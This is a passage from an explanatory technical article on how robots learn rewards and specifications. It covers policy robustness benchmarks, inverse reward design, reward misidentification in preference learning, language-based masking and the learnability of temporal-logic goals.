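| Lee and colleagues' model | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

This is direct evidence that a reward learned elsewhere can improve a policy in a new setting. Two tasks are too few to show how often it would work, but the results are consistent with simulations in which more accurate reward models led to better policies.

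The reward model also had to learn to take the instruction into account. Lee and colleagues paired videos of successful attempts with different instructions, which the robot had only partly fulfilled or not fulfilled at all, and cut other videos short. Without these examples, the average error of a smaller version of the model rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

### Do newer policies follow instructions in changed scenes?

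The cloned policy in Fu and colleagues' experiment was small, so its failure is weak evidence about the policies robots use now. Vision-language-action models are much larger and turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Many of them succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks, but its test tasks differ from its training tasks only by tiny changes in where the objects start.

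*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested three policies, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with larger changes to the objects, their positions, the wording, the task and the surroundings. All three nearly always failed when objects were in new positions or the task changed. The best result the paper highlights for new positions is a 38% success rate for π0.5 on one group of tasks, where the other two scored 0.

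The failures suggest that the policies had memorised movements. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, a policy still reached for where the bottle had been. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm still made nearly the same movements. A policy could put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on as separate tasks, but failed when given both in one instruction.

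*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of change. Success rates for four of them show how much the type of change matters.

| Policy | Original | Reworded instruction | Objects moved or added | Different starting pose | Different camera view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 26.8% | 31.6% | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 61.0% | 70.4% | 6.6% | 15.8% |
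| UniVLA | 95.2% | 71.8% | 34.3% | 50.3% | 4.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 81.5% | 77.1% | 37.2% | 59.7% |

OpenVLA-OFT seems to handle new wording well partly because it often ignores the instruction. On one group of tasks, it did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one. When Fei and colleagues asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to carry out the original task. The policies failed this task variant even though the environment was familiar and its dynamics had not changed.

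More varied training data helps with some of these problems. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional recordings, which raised its overall score on their benchmark from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success from a different starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

By October 2026, the overall score had risen further, to 87.8% for the policy presented in *ΔWAM* (2026), compared with 85.7% for π0.5. The ΔWAM policy was fine-tuned only on the original LIBERO demonstrations. It succeeded 96.2% of the time from different starting poses and 91.2% with reworded instructions, but changed viewpoints and large rearrangements remain a problem. Current policies are much less fragile than those of 2025 under many of these changes. However, the seven categories don't include a change of goal, so a high score doesn't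 show that a policy would pursue a new one, such as fetching the tomato sauce.

Overall scores also mix fragility with general ability, since a policy that was already weak will do badly after any change. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) instead measures how much each policy's score drops from its score in unchanged conditions.

None of these benchmarks tests whether a robot that re-optimises a learned reward would do better under the same changes. The *ReWiND* experiments compare reward-based practice with a small policy trained from scratch, and *RoboReward* uses the reward to improve an existing policy. Both results suggest that learned rewards are useful for correcting policies as well as replacing them.

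That correction may fail when a policy confidently performs the wrong task. Zhang and colleagues found that their reward didn't help such a policy, partly because their training method keeps the policy close to its original behaviour and partly because unlearning takes a long time. A robot that keeps reaching for the soup when someone asks for tomato sauce may therefore need a different starting policy as well as a better reward.

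## What happens to feature weights when new objects appear?

Feature weights give sensible behaviour around a new object only if training showed how the object's features should affect the robot's choices. Suppose a robot has learned to take a cup to the sink and keep off the rug, and then meets a power cable on the floor. If training included no cables, the robot's weight for them is arbitrary. If cables always appeared alongside something else, the robot may have attached the penalty to the wrong thing. And if the robot has no feature for cables, no choice of weights can make it avoid them.

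### A power cable in the kitchen

The earlier weights were +10 for the cup in the sink, −5 for each rug tile and −0.1 for each step. Suppose the robot can also detect cables. Monday's kitchen had no cable, so the cable's weight did not affect any route's score. Tuesday's kitchen has no rug, but a cable lies across the short route. Crossing it takes 8 steps and going round takes 14, so crossing scores 9.2 plus the cable's weight and going round scores 8.6. The robot will cross unless the weight is below −0.6. Many learning methods leave a weight near 0 when the data don't affect it, so this robot would probably drive over the cable.

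Now suppose that on Monday a cable ran under the whole rug and the robot detected both. Every rug tile was also a cable tile, so only the sum of the two weights mattered. A penalty of 5 on the rug alone, 5 on the cable alone, or 2.5 on each would fit equally well. If the cable is on bare floor on Tuesday, a robot that put the whole penalty on the rug will ignore the cable. The instruction "keep off the rug" is evidence for putting the penalty on the rug, but the speaker may have mentioned the rug only because it shows where the cable is.

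The robot may also have features only for floor coverings, in which case it can't distinguish a cable from bare floor. Or it may have a feature for cables in general when the speaker cares only about the one that powers the freezer.

| Problem | What training determines | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| No cable in training | Nothing about the cable's weight | An environment with a cable, or a question about one |
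| Cable always under the rug | The sum of the two weights | An environment that separates them, or a stated reason |
| No feature for the cable | Only the weights of other features | A new feature |

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed a way to recognise undetermined and confounded weights. A designer usually writes a reward with a particular training environment in mind, so inverse reward design (IRD) treats it as evidence only of what the designer wants there. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in training:

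P(written reward | true weights) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned in training)

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the true weights are w:

P(w | written reward) ∝ [exp(β × w·n) / Z(w)] × P(w)

Here n lists the average feature totals, such as steps and rug tiles, that the robot would collect in training by optimising the written reward. Their weighted sum, w·n, is the reward this behaviour would earn if w were correct. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written. Dividing by Z(w) means w gains support only if the written reward leads to better behaviour than the alternatives.

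Suppose a designer wrote the −5 rug penalty for the kitchen with a clear path, where the robot can take 14 steps around the rug or 8 steps that cross two rug tiles. Suppose also that half the rewards they could have written lead to one route and half to the other. With β at 1, the relative support is 0.35 for a true rug weight of 0, 0.9999 for −5 and 1 for −100. IRD therefore gives less support to a weight of 0 but doesn't favour −5 over −100, even though the designer wrote −5. This is reasonable if the designer adjusted the number only until the robot behaved well, but it wastes information if they chose −5 with care.

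In the main example, a robot crosses grass and dirt to reach a target. The designer didn't think of lava, and the training map has none. Every route therefore has a lava total of 0, so the lava weight disappears from w·n and from every term of Z(w). If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, the designer's reward leaves the lava weight's probabilities unchanged. A robot that takes the reward literally treats the missing penalty as 0 and drives through lava when that is shorter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot plan for the worst of several plausible sets of weights, which keeps it out of lava but would also keep it away from an unfamiliar pot of gold.

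In the simulations in Inverse Reward Design (IRD), 5% of each test map was lava, and the IRD robot entered it much less often than a robot that took the designer's reward literally. It also did so when it had no lava feature, only 50 sensor readings per cell. The designer fitted a reward to readings from dirt, grass and the target, but many rewards that penalised lava-like readings would have worked as well in training. All methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target. The classifier could label lava as the target, which hid that the terrain was new.

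IRD can also detect confounded weights. In another test, two terrain sensors always agreed in training, but on the test map one sensor identified some cells as the target and the other identified them as grass. If the target is worth 1 and grass −0.2, such a cell is worth 1 under a reward that uses only the first sensor, −0.2 under one that uses only the second, and 0.4 under one that weights them equally. All three rewards lead to the same behaviour in training, so they are equally well supported under IRD. The literal robot used whichever sensor the designer happened to include in the reward.

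This works only if the true reward is among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of encoding terrain as red, green and blue values. A weight that penalises red lava would also penalise brown dirt, so probably no set of weights would describe what the designer wants.

### Combining rewards from separate environments

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, extended IRD to designers who write a different reward for each training environment. Each reward is separate evidence about the same true weights, so the probabilities multiply:

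P(w | all rewards) ∝ P(reward 1 | w, environment 1) × P(reward 2 | w, environment 2) × … × P(w)

A designer could write one reward for a kitchen with a rug and another for a kitchen with a cable. Each reward leaves the absent object's weight undetermined, but together they limit both weights. They still don't determine which object the robot should cross when it can't avoid both, so the designer would also need to consider a kitchen where that happens.

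The researchers tested this with 30 people in a grid world and 60 people planning the movements of a robot arm. Participants adjusted sliders until the robot's path matched one they had been given. Writing a separate reward for each training environment took 51.4% less time on average than finding one reward for all of them, and led to 69.8% lower suboptimality in new environments. The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With two features or all five, the methods did about equally well.

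### Asking about undetermined weights

A feature can appear in training and still have an undetermined weight if it never affects the best choice. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a designer who would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She writes a reward for price and stopovers, and her agent correctly buys a $7 nonstop daytime flight. She therefore doesn't notice that she left out overnight flights until the agent later buys one.

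Inverse reward design (IRD) can infer only that the $7 flight was the best on offer. In Mindermann and colleagues' method, the designer chooses between two deliberately incomplete rewards, one that leads to a $6 overnight flight and one that leads to an $8 daytime flight. If she chooses the second, avoiding an overnight flight matters more to her than the $1 difference in price. In simulations, after as few as five small questions like this, the learned rewards did better in new environments than those from plain IRD.

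These questions compare behaviour in the training environment, so they can't reveal anything about a cable that was never there. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) searches for simulated environments that allow more useful questions. It samples several sets of weights that are still plausible, plans the best path for each and asks the user to compare the most informative pair of paths. For example, it could add a cable to a simulated kitchen and ask the user to choose between a route over it and a route around it. In tests with a tabletop robot and a delivery robot, it learned rewards more accurately than earlier methods. But it can vary only what the designer has made adjustable, such as terrain or object positions, so the designer still has to think of including cables.

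The robot may also learn little about a cable in plain view if the person demonstrating isn't paying attention to it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own β. When a feature's β is near 0, the demonstrations are equally probable whatever the feature's weight. Someone who always keeps a cup well away from a laptop probably cares about the laptop. If the distance varies widely, they may not care, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The robot says which feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind. Judging attention by how much a feature varies could miss a cable that was absent from training, because a feature that never varies looks like one the person controlled carefully.

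A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaced the extra demonstrations with choices between two paths. Its prior keeps the weights learned well from the demonstrations, treats all values of the uncertain weights as equally plausible, and keeps the weights of irrelevant features near 0. After five questions in simulation, the learned rewards scored 13.0% higher on average than those learned with the standard method. In a study with 12 people, the new prior and a reminder of which feature to consider both helped.

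The user study gave the robot the correct division of features, but in practice a language model has to judge which ones are irrelevant. If the model classed cables as irrelevant, the robot would start out nearly certain that it could ignore them.

### High learned reward and low true reward

A robot can run into these problems even if nobody changes the environment, because optimising a learned reward may take it to situations that the training data didn't cover. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this with rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of runs. They use the term "reward misidentification" to describe cases where a learned reward predicts new comparisons well but leads to bad behaviour when a robot optimises it.

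The three tasks were moving a simulated arm to a target, feeding a patient and scratching a patient's itch. The answers to 52,326 comparisons came from a known true reward. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is for a policy trained on the learned reward and the second is for one trained on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Learned reward earned | True reward earned | Success rate |
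|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The policies trained on the learned reward scored higher on it than the successful policies did. They therefore failed because of the reward, not because of poor training.

In nearly all the training runs for the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Moving the spoon further in that direction usually brought it closer to the mouth, and the learned reward was based on the direction instead of the distance. The robot therefore tried to move the spoon behind the patient's head.

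In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. The true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the reward model's inputs also included the joints' angles and speeds. Speed was slightly correlated with reward in training, and a spinning arm can reach much higher speeds than any in the training data. Removing these "distractor" features greatly improved performance. Removing distractors didn't help with feeding, where the true reward also used the misleading feature.

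Mistakes and other noise in the comparisons made misidentification worse, often without reducing test accuracy. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than models that had 98.5% accuracy and were trained on less data. The EPIC distance could also be misleading. Rewards learned from noisy comparisons were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from clean ones when the distance was measured on the training runs, but further away when it was measured on the situations that the trained policies reached.

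Tien and colleagues also tested what happens when a feature is missing. In a separate feeding experiment, a reward model that could observe everything relevant led to 97.3% success. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, success fell to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy with the same restricted view still succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the policy didn't need to observe the food.

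Having all the raw information may not be enough either. The scratching robot failed even with more data, a larger reward model, no distractors and perfect answers. Its performance improved sharply only when the researchers added a feature that recorded whether it had just scratched successfully.

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) examined the problem when all the runs have been recorded in advance. They designed six small grid tasks with misleading cues based on position, colour or extra observations. In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. Successful runs end with the agent standing still at the goal, so a reward model may learn to reward still water, which the agent can get by stopping anywhere.

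The method chooses the most informative recorded runs and places them in a single ranking, so each answer also settles other comparisons. It had the highest average score on five of the six tasks. On a task with lava, for example, it scored 17.7, compared with 8.7 for standard preference learning. All the methods did badly on the sixth task. The evidence for an improvement is modest because each method had only five runs and the results differed widely between runs.

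### Giving a reason in words

A stated reason can separate two features that always occurred together in training. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated tasks in which a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube was always the same colour in training, and the colours were swapped for the test. On the task of picking up the larger cube, a reward model trained on images from that task alone was right 83.3% of the time before the swap and 16.7% after it.

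Their method, ReCouPLe, also learns from a reason such as "the cube is larger". It converts the reason into a direction in the model's internal representation and splits each run's score into a part along that direction and a remainder. Training makes only the first part account for the preference. After the swap, accuracy was 70.7% with two training tasks and 96.0% with four. Without reasons, the same tasks gave 16.7% and 53.3%. Part of the improvement therefore came from the variety of tasks, since the larger cube was red in some and blue in others.

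The models trained on several tasks without reasons had also received the instruction to pick up "the larger cube", and they still relied on colour, so naming the right feature in an instruction doesn't ensure that the learned reward uses it. However, the reasons in this experiment were always true and came from a program. A real speaker might give a vague or incomplete reason.

### Using an instruction to mask irrelevant details

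Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use the instruction itself to identify what the reward should depend on. They tested their method with a robot arm carrying a coffee mug near a person, a laptop and a table. Nineteen numbers describe the state, of which 12 give the position and rotation of the robot's gripper and seven give the positions of the person, laptop and table. The method has three steps:

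1. If the instruction is ambiguous, GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path and clarifies the instruction. "Stay away" might become "Stay away from the laptop".
2. GPT-4o marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant or irrelevant to the instruction. The result is the mask.
3. The reward model trains on demonstrations as in ordinary IRL, with an extra penalty for relying on irrelevant numbers.

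To compute the penalty, the method adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and measures how much the reward changes:

total loss = IRL loss + λ × average over states of Σ |reward after changing number j − original reward|

The sum covers every number j that the mask marks as irrelevant, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the laptop was always near the person in the demonstrations, ordinary IRL might learn to avoid the person. The mask for "stay away from the laptop" marks the person's position as irrelevant, so the penalty applies to any reward that changes with that position.

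The simulated tests used 242 possible preferences. For each of five features, such as the distance to the laptop, a preference could be to stay near, stay away or not care. The researchers measured how often each learned reward picked the better of two unseen paths. One baseline, based on Fu and colleagues' work, gave the reward model the instruction but no mask. Another baseline, explicit masking, set the irrelevant numbers to 0. The researchers also ran both kinds of masking with perfect masks.

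Masked IRL matched the unmasked baseline or outperformed it by up to 15%. The baseline needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to reach similar performance. On a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, masks from the language model reduced the suboptimality of the chosen paths by 44.8% compared with the unmasked baseline. Perfect masks reduced it by 59.4%, so errors in the language model's masks made the paths noticeably worse.

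### When the mask is wrong

If a mask marks an irrelevant number as relevant, the reward model only loses some protection against misleading correlations. Marking a relevant number as irrelevant is worse, because training then penalises the model for learning what the speaker wants.

The researchers measured two kinds of error for six simple preferences: marking irrelevant numbers as relevant, which lowers precision, and leaving out relevant ones, which lowers recall.

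| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 78.9% | 100% |
| Ambiguous | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified | 70.5% | 88.2% |

With clear instructions, all the errors were the less harmful kind. Clarifying an ambiguous instruction removed many irrelevant numbers but didn't improve recall, perhaps because the clarified version was correct only 76.4% of the time.

The penalty is a soft constraint, so strong evidence from the demonstrations can still override a bad mask. Explicit masking deletes the masked information. It worked well with perfect masks but poorly with the language model's masks, especially when there were more demonstrations.

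A correct mask may also cause problems with new objects. Suppose the state includes a cable's position and the speaker says only "keep off the rug". The mask will probably mark the cable as irrelevant, and training will then push its effect on the reward towards 0, whereas IRD would leave that weight undetermined. Masking assumes that the speaker doesn't care about what they leave out, which is usually right for accidental correlations but risky for hazards they had no reason to mention. Hwang and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty estimates to the masks, which might reduce this risk.

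If the cable isn't among the 19 numbers, a better language model won't help, even with the instruction "stay away from the cable," because the mask can only select from those numbers. If the demonstrations all went around a cable in the same place, the reward model might learn to avoid that place, and the robot would keep avoiding it after someone moved the cable.

### Adding a missing feature

A robot can sometimes detect from a person's correction that its list of features is incomplete. For example, someone might push the arm away from a cable, and no combination of the known features would explain the push. In that case, the method in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) changes the weights less, so that the robot doesn't conclude, for instance, that the person dislikes the table, but it doesn't identify the missing feature.

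*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) went further and had the robot ask the person to teach it a new feature. In the version described in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the robot asks when its estimate of β for the correction falls below a threshold. The person then guides the arm through several short movements, each starting where the feature is strong, such as directly above the cable. The robot learns the feature from its raw state, so its sensors must still register the cable in some form. It also asks only after someone corrects it, and by then it may have already unplugged the freezer.

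## Does a temporal-logic formula mean the same in every environment?

A temporal-logic formula sets the same conditions for success in every environment, as long as its terms still refer to the right things. Feature weights are less stable, because the effect of a penalty of 5 on a robot's behavior depends on how long the detour to avoid it is and how often the robot slips. But when a robot learns by practice, there is often no guarantee that it has learned to satisfy a formula, and the usual remedies bring back some of the dependence on distance that formulas avoid. A formula also provides no way to choose among plans when all of them fail.

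### The operators

Computer scientists first used linear temporal logic (LTL) to check that systems behave as intended, and researchers now also translate instructions into it. For example, the system in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (2023) can translate a command to visit a shop twice, but only after visiting the bank.

A proposition is a statement, such as "on rug", that is true or false at each step. A formula combines propositions using "not", "and", "or" and four temporal operators.

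| Operator | True at a given step if | Kitchen example |
|---|---|---|
| next A | A is true one step later | next, cup in gripper |
| eventually A | A is true then or at some later step | eventually cup in sink |
| always A | A is true then and at every later step | always not on rug |
| A until B | B is true then or at some later step, and A is true at every step before that | not on rug until cup in sink |

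The operators can be nested. "Eventually (cup washed and eventually cup in cupboard)" puts two tasks in order. "Always eventually at charger" means that the robot keeps returning to its charger, while "eventually always at charger" means that it goes there and stays.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first step. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats a formula as a function that gives a run a score of 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. When actions have random effects, the robot tries to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula.

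Two formulas can fit the same behavior in one kitchen but allow different behavior in another. "Not on rug until cup in sink" lets the robot walk on the rug after it delivers the cup, whereas "eventually cup in sink and always not on rug" doesn't. If the robot kept off the rug and stopped at the sink in the first kitchen, its behavior fits both formulas. If it then has to reach a charger across the rug in a new kitchen, the first formula allows it to cross the rug, while the second requires it to go around. The instruction "keep off the rug" could mean either.

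### The case against rewards

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) compares a reward function to a computer program that takes an environment as input and outputs a policy. A good program should work on every input, but designers often have to adjust the reward and retrain the agent when the environment changes. They also have to assign numerical values to events like scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

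In their main example, the aim is to maximise the chance of reaching the goal without ever touching a bad state, and the agent can choose between two actions. Action a1 passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. Action a2 usually reaches the goal without touching a bad state, but with probability p the agent ends up in a bad state forever. In the kitchen, a1 could mean crossing one rug tile, and a2 could mean going round the rug at the risk of getting a wheel permanently stuck in its fringe.

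Suppose the goal is worth 1 point, each step in a bad state costs r points, and the discount factor is γ. Counting from the first step after the choice, the values are

value of a1 = −r + γ

value of a2 = (1 − p) × γ − p × r/(1 − γ)

The last term is large because a trapped agent pays r at every step. Action a2 is better if

r × (1 − p/(1 − γ)) > p × γ

With γ at 0.8, being trapped costs 5r in total. If p is 0.1, the condition becomes 0.5r > 0.08, so any penalty above 0.16 works. If p is 0.3, it becomes −0.5r > 0.24, which no positive penalty satisfies. Raising the penalty only makes a2 look worse:

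| p | Penalty r | Value of a1 | Value of a2 | Better under the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.67 | a1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.22 | a2 |
| 0.3 | 1 | −0.20 | −0.94 | a1 |
| 0.3 | 10 | −9.20 | −14.44 | a1 |

The formula "no bad state until the goal" doesn't need adjusting. Action a1 satisfies it with probability 0 and a2 with probability 1 − p, so a2 is better whenever p is below 1. (One sentence in the paper names a1 as the formula's choice, but the rest of its argument shows that this is a misprint.)

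The example rules out only rewards that use the same penalty for every bad state and keep γ at 0.8. A designer who knew the map could penalise only the bad state on a1's route. When p is 0.3, lowering γ to 0.6 would also work with any penalty above 0.72. But the designer would need to know the environment to make either change, which supports Littman and colleagues' point.

### Remembering the bad state

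The formula does better because satisfying it depends on whether a bad state has already occurred. The reward in the example counts visits to bad states but can't record that one has already occurred. Littman and colleagues explain that their method adds this memory to the state, so a reward can use it too.

How the reward uses the memory also matters. The table shows the penalty needed to make a2 better, with γ at 0.8.

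| Reward | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty at every bad step | above 0.16 | none works | none works |
| Penalty at the first bad step only | above 0.09 | above 0.34 | above 7.2 |
| No goal reward after a bad step | no penalty needed | no penalty needed | no penalty needed |

Applying the penalty only once allows a solution for every p below 1, but the right value still depends on p. Withholding the goal reward removes that dependence, because a1 then receives no reward and a2 receives some whenever it succeeds. The earlier reward program could use the same rule.

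Researchers call a reward function with this kind of finite memory a reward machine. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) shows why memory is sometimes necessary, with the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. Suppose the car tries to maximise its average reward per step over an endless run. Visiting once and then staying at home earns the same average as never leaving, unless the reward can depend on whether the visit has happened.

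### Why memory isn't always enough

Discounting creates another difficulty because it can reverse a formula's ranking of two options. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that reaches the sink in one step with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it stuck. Or it can wait at a door that has a 1% chance of opening at each step and leads straight to the sink. Under "eventually at sink", waiting is better because the door is certain to open at some point. But if reaching the sink is worth 1 point and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the shortcut is worth 0.45 and waiting only about 0.08.

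Raising γ to 0.999 would make waiting better, but an even slower door would reverse the choice again. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that no discounted reward chosen without knowing the transition probabilities leads to the best policy for "eventually" under all of them, even if the reward can depend on the whole history. The proof starts with a door that never opens, so the reward has to favour the shortcut by some margin. It then lets the door open, but so rarely that the discounted return from waiting barely changes, and adds a small risk to the shortcut. The reward still favours the shortcut, although waiting is now the only way to be certain of reaching the goal.

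Long-run average rewards avoid this because a delay of any finite length has no effect on the average. Alur and colleagues show that, with memory, such rewards can reproduce simple "eventually" and "always" goals. They also show that a machine whose only input is the truth of the propositions can't reproduce "always eventually", since it may give a higher average reward to runs in which the event happens more often. The 2024 paper solves this by also giving the machine the environment's states and actions as input. A reward machine can then reproduce any LTL goal without the transition probabilities, but someone has to construct a new machine when the states or actions change, even though the formula can stay the same.

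Many practical algorithms instead turn the formula into a reward with an adjustable setting, such as a discount factor. Alur and colleagues describe several such algorithms that find the best policy if the setting is high enough. The required value depends on the transition probabilities, so a setting that worked in one kitchen could fail in another, even with the same formula.

### When success depends on a probability of exactly 1

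Suppose a robot has to stay off the rug forever and can wait in one of two spots. It never slips in the first spot, but in the second it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of slipping onto the rug at each step. If it waits in the second spot forever, it is certain to slip eventually, so the formula "always not on rug" has a 100% chance of being satisfied in the first spot and no chance in the second. Yet a robot that tries the second spot for 1,000 steps has about a 90% chance of not slipping.

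Littman and colleagues use an example like this to argue that plain LTL is too sensitive to small differences in probability for learning. A learner cannot distinguish a probability of exactly 1 from one slightly below it in any finite number of trials. Planning in a simulator has the same weakness. If the simulator swaps the two spots, its probabilities are each off by only 0.0001, but the best plan in the simulator is certain to fail in the real kitchen.

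A discounted reward is much less sensitive. If the robot earns 1 point for each step until it slips and γ is 0.99, the safe spot is worth 100 points and the other about 99, so choosing the wrong one reduces the reward by about 1%.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) turned the argument into a general proof in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. They asked when a learner can be "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning it finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a limited amount of practice. The limit may depend on the number of states and actions but not on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know.

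Their proof uses pairs of environments that are hard to tell apart. Suppose one button opens the kitchen door and another jams it permanently, but each press has an effect only with probability p. The two environments differ in which button does which. Until a press has an effect, the robot can only guess. To choose correctly with probability at least 1 − δ in both environments, it needs at least

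log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

presses. For a 90% chance, that means 16 presses if p is 0.1, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Because the robot doesn't know p, no number of presses chosen in advance is enough.

Yang and colleagues prove that a formula is PAC-learnable if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run satisfies it. "Cup in sink within 100 steps" meets this condition, but "not on rug until cup in sink" doesn't, because a robot that hasn't delivered the cup yet may still do so later. In experiments, existing LTL algorithms needed far more practice as p fell, which the proof predicts. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC guarantee exists for "always" goals.

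These are worst-case results about learning in an unknown environment. A robot with an exact model of the dynamics can still plan for a formula, and a robot given the smallest transition probability can also obtain a guarantee. In the second case, someone moving the robot to a new kitchen would have to supply that kitchen's smallest transition probability along with the formula.

A robot without that information can still learn in the limit. The 2024 paper proved this for all LTL goals, and *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct method for goals of the form "eventually reach one of these states". At each stage, its algorithm lowers its guess for the smallest transition probability (½, then ¼, then ⅛), reduces the allowed error, and practises enough to get a nearly optimal policy if the guess is low enough. With probability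 1, every policy after some stage is exactly optimal, but the robot can't tell when it has reached that stage because it depends on the unknown dynamics.

### Operators that expire

Littman and colleagues' own remedy is geometric LTL, in which each temporal operator has a fixed chance of expiring at every step. "Eventually" and "until" fail if they expire before the robot reaches the goal. "Always" succeeds if it expires before the robot breaks the rule. With a 1% chance of expiry per step, the robot has a 100% chance of success in the safe waiting spot and about 99% in the other, so a small error in the probabilities now changes the chance of success only slightly.

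To find a policy, the method combines the environment's states with extra states that track progress on the formula, gives a reward of 1 for satisfying the formula, and solves the combined problem. Littman and colleagues tested one formula in two grids. It required the agent to reach a red cell without touching a blue one, and then reach a green cell. In the second grid, blue cells formed a partial wall between red and green. The agent went around the wall to reach red, then straight through it to green, because the ban on blue no longer applied once it had reached red. The same formula led to suitable behaviour on both maps, although each had only 25 cells and planning used known dynamics.

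Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, later proved that every geometric LTL formula is PAC-learnable. The reason is that events far in the future hardly affect the score. If two runs are identical for the first H steps, their scores differ by at most

(1 − product of the operators' expiry probabilities)^H

If a formula has one operator with a 1% chance of expiring per step, 459 steps are enough to determine its score to within 0.01. With two such operators, the bound rises to about 46,000 steps. The number actually needed may be lower, but complicated formulas could still need many more steps than simple ones.

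### The return of scale

Expiry makes a formula learnable by giving it a time scale, so its effect depends on the size of the map. Littman and colleagues note that their policies tend to favour quick success. The following calculation, which is not from their paper, shows how this preference can change a robot's route.

Suppose the formula "not on rug until cup in sink" has a 0.99 chance of remaining in force at each step. The robot can take a safe 20-step route or a 10-step route with a 10% risk of touching the rug. On a second map, both routes are twice as long but the risk is the same.

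| Map | Safe route | Risky route | Better with expiry | Better under plain LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99²⁰ = 0.818 | 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.814 | Safe | Safe |
| Twice as large | 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.669 | 0.9 × 0.99²⁰ = 0.736 | Risky | Safe |

The robot accepts a 10% risk whenever doing so saves 11 steps or more. Like the rug penalty, this sets an exchange rate that the speaker never mentioned. Raising the survival chance to 0.999 moves the threshold to 106 steps, but the robot has to consider about ten times as many steps to determine the score.

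A fixed deadline has a similar effect. With a deadline of 30 steps, the robot could take the safe route on the original map, but only the risky route would be short enough on the larger map. Either way, someone has to choose a time scale that suits the new environment. Plain LTL doesn't require that choice, but it lacks the general guarantee for goals without a deadline.

### When no plan satisfies the formula

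Even when a robot knows the dynamics perfectly, a formula can fail to help it choose between plans, as in the doorway kitchen, where every plan fails equally. Littman and colleagues' example has the same problem when p is 1. Action a1 touches one bad state and reaches the goal, while a2 leaves the agent trapped forever, but neither can satisfy "no bad state until the goal". Under the original reward with a penalty of 1, a1 is better because it is worth −0.2, while a2 is worth −5.

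Following a formula can also mean taking a bad gamble when success is unlikely but possible. If p is 0.99, a2 has a 1% chance of a clean run and a 99% chance of trapping the agent. It is still better than a1 under the formula. Someone with wet varnish under the rug might accept those odds, but someone worried about wear probably wouldn't. The reward that favoured a1 at p = 0.3 may therefore have been right for some speakers. The example shows that this reward can't represent a wish for the highest chance of a clean run, but it doesn't show that people usually have that wish.

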